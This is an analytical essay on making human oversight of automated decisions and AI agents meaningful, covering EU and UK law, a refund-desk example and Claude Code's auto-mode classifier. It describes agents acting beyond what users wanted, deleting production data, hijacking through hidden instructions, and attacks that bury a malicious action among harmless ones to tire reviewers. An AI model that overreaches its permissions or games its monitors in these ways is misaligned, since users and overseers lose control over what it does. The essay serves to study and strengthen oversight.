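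Button's objection is still a useful warning to anyone who draws a workflow as boxes and arrows. Hutchins himself writes that people "cannot be described entirely in computational terms", and that whom they talk to, and how, depends on how the group is organised. A diagram of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge would show an arrow from the lookouts to the second officer. Their reports did reach him, but he did not act on them. Lützhöft and Dekker think differences of rank or culture may help explain why.

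Responsibility is a harder problem. Two people can each do half of a long sum and get the right total without understanding what it is for, but it is less clear that they can each be half responsible for a wrong payment. Being responsible for a mistake involves explaining it, putting it right and changing whatever led to it, and someone who saw only half the process may be unable to do any of these. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, a person who lacked the knowledge or power to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it. This could be true of everyone in a workflow made up of relays, so the system might catch most of its errors and still leave no one responsible for the rest.

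A reasonable reply is that one person can be responsible for the arrangement while the work of catching errors is spread across it. Unlike the clerk, a manager may know how often bad refunds get through and have the power to change how the refund desk works. But the objection is still partly right, because the system then depends on at least one person's judgment about how it works.

It also assumes that someone can act on the whole workflow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines who can act on each risk. An organisation that runs all the agents can change any of them. When agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address, and currently nobody can act on some of these risks.

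### What the system must contain

A system that oversees itself needs a standard for what counts as a bad outcome, because without one there is no way to tell whether a mismatch between two of its parts is a problem. Blomberg notes a similar limit on Hutchins's approach, which works best for groups with an overall goal. The system also needs evidence that does not pass through the part being checked and that the part's answer cannot overwrite. A mismatch has to stop the case before the decision takes effect, whoever or whatever notices it. Someone also has to know how often these checks fail and be able to change them.

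An auditor can test these requirements by planting a fault in the source that the checks share and following it to the end of the workflow. On the *Royal Majesty*, this would have meant disconnecting the GPS antenna in safe, open water and waiting to see who noticed. If every check still passes, they amount to a single check, however many people and programs carry them out.

The refund desk as a whole doesn't qualify as oversight. The first agent, the clerk, the second agent and sometimes a colleague all handle a double refund, but three of the four work mainly from what the first agent proposes. The order history is a separate source if it lists past refunds, but no one checks it for small amounts. A large refund that the clerk rejects can still go out through a colleague. No part of the desk is responsible for making sure a customer isn't paid twice.

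The shop could fix this fault without any judgment from the clerk. Its payment records show last week's refund, regardless of what the first agent reports about the new one. If the payment software checked each new refund against those records and held any repeat for the manager, the desk as a whole would oversee double refunds. But a refund for goods the customer never sent back would still go through, because the payment records don't include returns.

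## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

European data protection law protects the person a decision is about, so it may help a customer who was owed a refund and didn't get one. It does nothing to stop the refund desk errors discussed so far, such as double refunds, which cost the shop money.

Suppose the shop's first agent can also propose refusing a request, and the clerk approves or rejects the proposal on the same screen. The auditor's seeded double refunds did not test how the clerk handles refusals. A clerk who questions every large payment might still approve every refusal without checking it, since refusals save the shop money.

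### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

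The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person, because Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply if someone really takes part in the decision. European regulators anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, under which an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to be more than "a token gesture", the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), builds on these guidelines.

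An employee with no influence on the result is a relay. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, first considers whether the reviewer has the power to change the outcome. A prison officer lacks it if they can change neither a prisoner's predicted risk of reoffending nor the parole decision based on it. The AEPD then considers the reviewer's training and independence. A reviewer may hesitate to question an expensive system, or may work under a limit on how many of its decisions they can dispute. The reviewer also needs the means to intervene before the decision takes effect, including enough information and time. Someone reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages each day would need to read 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible.

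These requirements are much the same as the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, but here a decision that fails them legally counts as automated. The refund clerk would probably fail. A rejected proposal goes to a colleague, so the clerk's authority is doubtful. The clerk sees the agent's one-line reason but not the customer's message. If the customer wrote that the kettle arrived broken and the agent summarised this as "changed mind", the clerk has not considered all the relevant data, however long they spend on the case.

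It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the refusal at all. Refusing a customer money owed under a contract affects their legal rights, but the rule is meant for serious effects, and a regulator might not consider the loss of a $40 refund serious. The shop could also argue that it needs automated decisions to carry out its contracts. If that argument succeeded, the shop could keep the agent but would have to let customers reach a person who can reconsider the decision.

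### When a credit score is the decision

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

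In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. Its effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges therefore ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

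The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally couldn't. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. They left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

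The ruling does not define "strongly", and the judges did not examine what bank employees did with the scores. A bank's refusal rate, like a clerk's approval rate, is poor evidence of whether its loan officers exercised judgment, but it is much better evidence of who owes the customer an explanation, because even a careful loan officer can't explain how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

The refund shop would face this problem if it bought fraud scores from an outside firm and refused refunds to nearly everyone with a high score. The firm could then be making automated decisions about the shop's customers, and the clerk's involvement would not change that. It is harder to predict whether the same would be true if the clerk followed the score only sometimes.

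### Two reviewers and a symbolic act

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber employees had made a difference to the company's decisions to block the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious behaviour, which a specialist team in Kraków then investigated. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, and a third would settle any disagreement. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

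The appeal judges found that the human intervention in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what its staff had contributed in these cases or how qualified they were, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The judges treated the deactivations as automated decisions, so Uber had to explain the logic behind them.

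On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that it used to allocate work. Ola also made automatic deductions from drivers' pay, and the lower court had found no sign that a person reviewed the deductions beforehand.

Uber, unlike the refund shop, required two people to agree, but they were not independent checks because both saw the same flag and neither heard from the driver. Two clerks who rely on the same one-line reason are not independent checks either. The shop would also struggle to prove what either clerk had done, because its log records only a click. To convince judges like those in Amsterdam, the shop would need to record what the clerk opened, what the customer had said, and why the clerk agreed with the agent.

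### A British definition and an unfinished EU reform

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify cases that do or don't qualify.

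It also gives companies less reason to fake human review. An organisation can usually automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result, unless the decision relies on particularly sensitive data, such as health records. A British shop whose clerk only clicks to confirm refusals could therefore admit that they are automated and offer those safeguards instead.

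The UK regulator, the ICO, fills in some of what the Act leaves open with its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The shop could test this with the "mystery shopping" the ICO suggests, by creating refusals that contradict the customer's evidence and counting how many the clerk stops. The result may differ by amount, as it did for double refunds. If the clerk catches wrongful refusals over $500 and none below, the human involvement is arguably meaningful only for the large ones.

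The EU may change its own rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states had dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

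### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The GDPR's test is whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement.

The first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker either builds these measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

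The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. Its clauses are a useful test of a refund desk, even though refund desks are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| What Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to do | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The clerk sees one proposal at a time and has no figures on the agent's errors |
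| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The shop could warn the clerk, who might defer to the agent anyway |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The one-line reason leaves out facts the clerk needs |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clerk can reject a proposal, but the agent sends it to a colleague |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | The clerk has no control that stops either agent |

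The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A company could provide the tools and instructions and still not know whether its overseers catch anything.

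Johann Laux raises this problem in *The Human Interface*, an Oxford Internet Institute podcast recorded before the EU had finished amending the Act. An employer could give an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to say it has instructed them. To find out whether the instructions worked, someone would have to test the overseer afterwards. Laux would like to see such testing but concedes that checklists are faster and cheaper. The technical standards that should turn Article 14 into practical steps were also missing, and Laux says this is why the EU wanted to delay the article.

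The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, made the delay law. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July and moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

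Chiodo and colleagues argue that neither Article 22 nor Article 14 takes enough account of the different ways organisations can involve a person. They also describe a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. If the refund clerk can only approve or reject, the shop can explain a refusal by examining what the agent did, but it is less clear how responsible the clerk is for it. If the clerk and the agent work through the case together, the clerk has more say in the result, but it is harder to reconstruct how they reached it.

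### Meaningful human control

The word "meaningful" also appears in debates about weapons. In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is in the loop but might know nothing about the target. The phrase was popular partly because it left open what control involves.

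The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise account in 2018. It draws on a theory of moral responsibility developed by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if what produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this to systems of people and machines by setting two conditions:

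- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a civilian walks into the target area and this is a reason not to fire, the system must be able to hold fire.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced back to at least one person in its design or operation who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

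Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. An automatic safeguard can help a system meet the tracking condition, but adding a person who approves everything does not. The refund desk fails this condition on small double refunds because the earlier payment does not affect the outcome. An automatic check of the payment records would fix that, but the desk would still fail the condition for a customer whose kettle arrived broken if nothing in the system responded to the customer's message.

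Putting the clerk's name on a payment doesn't meet the tracing condition, because the clerk doesn't know how often the agent errs or why. The shop's manager could meet the condition by learning what the agent gets wrong and accepting responsibility for using it.

It is hard to say whose reasons should count. A manager might want the agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain. An agent that did so would respond to the manager's wishes but not to the customers' rights. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify *moral* reasons, which excludes this case, but people often disagree about which reasons are moral. An auditor can at least use a seeded case to test whether a fact that should matter changes the outcome.

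Diplomats have not settled the meaning either. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The current expert group was given until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. Its drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has resisted "meaningful human control", and its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

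### The moral crumple zone

Tracing responsibility to a person is fair only if that person had some control. Otherwise, they may become what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe how the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer control of the steering without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him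 with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers, and nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

The captain did choose the manual mode, so a crumple zone can include someone who made a real mistake. It is unfair because the blame doesn't extend to anyone else. Crootof and colleagues point out that the law can encourage this, since American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop. They accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who receives a software recommendation and remains free to examine the patient could meet that standard.

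The refund clerk doesn't meet this standard for most small refunds. If the shop disciplined the clerk over a wrongful refusal, it would be punishing someone who never saw the customer's message. It would also learn nothing about the agent that left the message out.

### Nine reasons to keep a person

Lawmakers often require a person without specifying what that person is for. Crootof and colleagues call one version of this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Faced with something an algorithm does badly, a policymaker adds a human who is supposed to do it well, and overlooks the new problems that arise when the two work together. The article uses the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. It also identifies nine roles that a person in the loop might have:

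| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about the risks |
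| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help people use the system |

A person can have several of these roles at once and perform only some of them well. The clerk at the refund desk is there mainly to correct errors, but mostly provides friction, since each payment waits for a click. The manager may also value the clerk as a stand-in who reassures customers and auditors. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

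Even when human reviewers correct some errors, many can remain. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It sent people automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check, and accused them of fraud if they didn't reply. A later audit found that the system was wrong in 93% of the cases it decided alone, and that 44% of the fraud findings reviewed by a human were also wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the reviewers helped. But a rule that merely required a reviewer would still have left many innocent people accused.

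### The value of a named person

Catching errors is only one of the nine roles, and some people defend human involvement even when it catches very few. A customer who has been refused may want to know who made the decision, to hear a reason and to point out what the software missed. Ali Shah, who leads responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, argues in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that having somebody accountable is central to relying on a business. For a serious decision, such as a prison sentence or a dismissal, being able to respond may matter to people even if it rarely changes the result.

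This is a good argument for letting people reach a person, and Article 22 supports it by guaranteeing human intervention for many automated decisions. A person who handles appeals also has an advantage over the clerk, because the customer can supply evidence that never passed through the agent, such as the patient's medical record in the Cigna case. But appeals protect only the people who make them, and Cigna expected few people to appeal.

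The argument is much weaker for a person who only signs. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if the person's explanation is inaccurate or invented afterwards. The customer would have a person's name and an explanation but no better chance of getting a mistake corrected, and might be less likely to appeal.

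Someone who answers for a decision needs the power to change it and access to what the customer said, but doesn't need to see every case. If the refund desk refuses 40 requests a day and a quarter of those customers appeal, a reviewer who works six hours a day, like the clerk, would have 36 minutes for each appeal, compared with the clerk's 54 seconds. The shop could put the reviewer's name on its refusals if the reviewer can order the payment directly and the first agent can't reverse it.

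## Changing the workflow so that human judgment counts

The audit showed that the refund clerk stops most bad refunds over $500 and very few of the smaller ones. In response, the shop can ask the clerk about fewer refunds, ask for decisions earlier, give the clerk evidence that doesn't come from the agent, or remove the clerk and say so. Any of these can go wrong, and a good redesign will probably combine several.

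### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that sending a reviewer fewer cases can strengthen oversight, because every routine request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one.

In Turan's model, an automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it without asking anyone, or because a tired reviewer approves it. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

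r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Up to that point they catch everything. Each further review costs them two percentage points, until they catch only one dangerous action in five. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50% at the fiftieth review and 20% from the sixty-fifth.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions a coding agent might take and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should not happen at all.

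| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending about two-thirds of them. But two-thirds is still 80 actions, so a reviewer with a capacity of 10 handles about the last 30 at the lowest catch rate. Sending fewer would keep the reviewer fresher, but the guard recognised danger so poorly in these deliberately difficult cases that it would have let even more of the dangerous actions through by itself. How far a firm can cut its requests therefore depends on how well its software chooses which actions to send.

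The study uses simulated reviewers, not people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh and never recovers, whereas real reviewers take breaks and make mistakes from the start. In Anthropic's trial, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Rest would do little to help reviewers like these, so a firm should find out what its reviewers catch when fresh before it reduces their workload.

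Whether an action is dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three personas, and the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan limits the argument to judgments of this kind, where people disagree and the outcome emerges late. Where records can show the right answer, Turan recommends measuring the person and the software against them and using whichever does better. The shop can check its payment records to see whether a refund is a repeat, so it has no reason to ask the clerk to judge that.

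Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% resisted the attack until about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time against either guard. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). At the refund desk, a fraudster could submit dozens of small, valid-looking claims before the one they most want approved.

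### How Claude Code screens actions

Claude Code's auto mode applies this idea on a large scale. Reading files, searching them, and editing those inside the project folder never need approval, and the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second pass reasons about it more carefully. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss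 rate for the two passes together could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The classifier originally saw only the user's messages and the actions the agent wanted to take. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier actions, because these may include web pages or files with hostile instructions. The refund clerk, by contrast, sees the agent's explanation but not the customer's message.

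Removing so much can leave out information the classifier needs. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since given the classifier some additional facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After these changes, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The testing firm Apollo Research designed those attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so neither figure measures its error rate in ordinary work.

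When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, or stops if it is running where nobody can answer. A similar limit at the refund desk would keep the first agent from resubmitting a rejected refund until someone gave in.

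Auto mode fails when its classifier lets through an action that the user should have been asked about. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could have settled this in a second by saying what they meant. Software that screens actions should therefore prompt the user more readily when consent is doubtful than when a command merely looks technical.

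### What happened in real sessions

Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic examined, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as serious. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

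The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it and may have differed from those who hadn't. Anthropic had already warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who took that advice would have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, where an agent could damage a production database. That could produce a difference between the groups even if the two methods were equally good.

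The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's share of serious harm would look smaller. Some harmful commands in the manual group may never have reached a person, because many users had written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. A better test would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm across all their sessions.

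Even so, the controlled trial had a result in the same direction. Together, the two results make a good case for replacing prompts that people approve out of habit, but they don't establish that the classifier is better than a person who reads the prompts.

Another of Anthropic's tests is weaker evidence for auto mode than it first appears. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they were reading. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without permission checks, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier's help.

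Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every prompt. The advice is sensible, but someone who has stopped watching may not notice when routine work becomes high-stakes, so it is safer to have the software enforce that boundary. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, required its user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

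### Asking earlier

Before the agent starts, a person can also decide what should happen. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they think about the plans. Deciding in advance also saves effort, because one rule can cover thousands of cases. The refund shop, for example, could have its payment software hold every repeat refund for the manager.

An early decision covers only the faults that someone foresaw, and it can go out of date. If the shop began to sell furniture that arrives in several deliveries, customers might be entitled to several refunds on one order, and the manager would be approving them all day.

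Bengio and colleagues recommend matching approval to how risky an action is and whether it can be reversed. Some developers are working on ways to undo a group of an agent's actions in one step. Where that is possible, a person can review the actions later and still prevent most of the harm. The refund shop could hold each payment overnight so the clerk could cancel it the next morning. But the delay helps only if someone reviews the payments, and it makes honest customers wait.

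### Supporting the reviewer

The classifier and the early rule both reduce what the person has to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi instead want firms to make the person better at overseeing the agent. They argue that developers and employers should take the attention and skill this requires as seriously as the agent's abilities.

Some of their measures add *deliberate friction*, which makes the reviewer think before approving. A reviewer might record a decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. At the refund desk, the clerk could read the customer's message and the payment record, enter an amount, and only then see the agent's proposal. The message and record would also give the clerk evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

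The friction has to come before the decision, because requiring paperwork after a rejection only encourages people to approve. Even well-placed friction can fail. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed all formed an opinion before looking at the AI's, and in two of the three departments they then mostly disregarded the AI's opinion. More evidence on the screen doesn't guarantee a better review either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display helped people catch errors faster but not more often.

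*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, so that nobody spends all day approving. *Practice without AI* maintains the skills a reviewer needs to judge the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend *role separation*, which means that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. This is easy at the refund desk, where the shop can stop ranking the clerk by speed. It is much harder for a programmer working alone with an agent, who approves each action but also wants the program finished.

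Much of this still needs testing. The paper is a position paper and reports no trial of its own. Its proposals draw mostly on earlier research about people and automation, and the evidence varies:

| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Research on AI-assisted decisions, including early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance |
| Rotation | A 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems, long before AI agents |
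| Practice without AI | Evidence that skills fade, which shows the need for a remedy but not that practice is enough |
| Role separation | The argument by Sterz and colleagues that overseers must want to do the job well |
| Seeded faults | Long use in airports, where scores went with success in covert tests |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a seeded fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They also propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case or stop asking for more information. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Employers may also be tempted to remove friction if staff complain about it and the benefit is hard to see.

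Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to handle whatever doesn't require judgment, and they want people to review related actions in batches instead of one at a time. The remaining disagreement is over how much a well-supported person would catch that the software misses. Anthropic's trial can't settle this, because its testers had ordinary prompts and none of this support. Researchers could test it by randomly giving some reviewers the friction and rotation, then seeding faults that the classifier is known to miss.

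### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah is testing a schedule for reducing human review of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

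The state and the company, Nolla Health, have limited the damage a mistake could do. The system treats only adults, prescribes only creams and other skin treatments, and does not handle severe acne. It chooses from a fixed set of approved treatments, so part of the medical judgment comes before any patient opens the app. These limits matter more after the first stage, because a physician who reviews a prescription the next day can correct it but not prevent it.

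A hundred patients is enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system makes a particular error with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that the error won't occur among the first 100 patients, and about an 8% chance that it won't occur among the first 500. If physicians checked a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions, they would see this error only about once every ten weeks.

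The numbers also depend on the physician recognising the error. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set pass marks for a similar pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. The AI passes if physicians agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine.

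A physician who approved everything without looking would agree with the AI 100% of the time, and the AI would pass. The pass mark is therefore informative only if the physicians are exercising judgment. Utah could check this by planting a few unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage, when a physician still sees every case. It could also separate the role of company adviser more clearly from that of overseeing physician. Nolla Health's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. This doesn't show that the reviews are biased, but Mitchell and colleagues advise against this kind of overlap.

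Agreement is also hard to interpret because competent doctors disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is more informative than a fixed pass mark, provided that the clinicians reached their opinions separately.

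In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot, partly because licensed physicians were still involved. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It is reassuring that the state had not let review lapse quickly, but the lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence that the AI is safe, because practitioners may have stopped its mistakes.

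The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the schedule for withdrawing review. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholars' concern that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in such pilots. That is accurate, but continuous review is worth keeping only if the reviewers would catch problems. A physician who studies 20 prescriptions closely may learn more about the system than one who clicks through 500. The stronger worry is that the system or its patients may change after review has shrunk, when few people would be checking. A schedule for withdrawing review should therefore specify which results would require reinstating it.

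### Removing the person openly

If a person is only a relay, removing them loses little protection and makes the lack of review obvious. Managers stop counting on a check that isn't happening, and the clerk no longer takes the blame for payments they had no real chance to stop. The firm can use the clerk's time for something useful. Staged withdrawal also makes the lack of review clear, because patients and regulators can find out that no physician approves prescriptions in advance after the first stage. The state can still hold the company responsible, as it did with Legion, whose agreement leaves the company liable if it harms a patient.

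When an organization removes a human review step, announcing the change matters as much as making it. At the Dutch police station, intelligence officers replaced the official forecasts without telling their managers, so the managers couldn't compare the two sets. A shop that stopped reviewing small refunds but kept the clerk's name on them would cause similar confusion.

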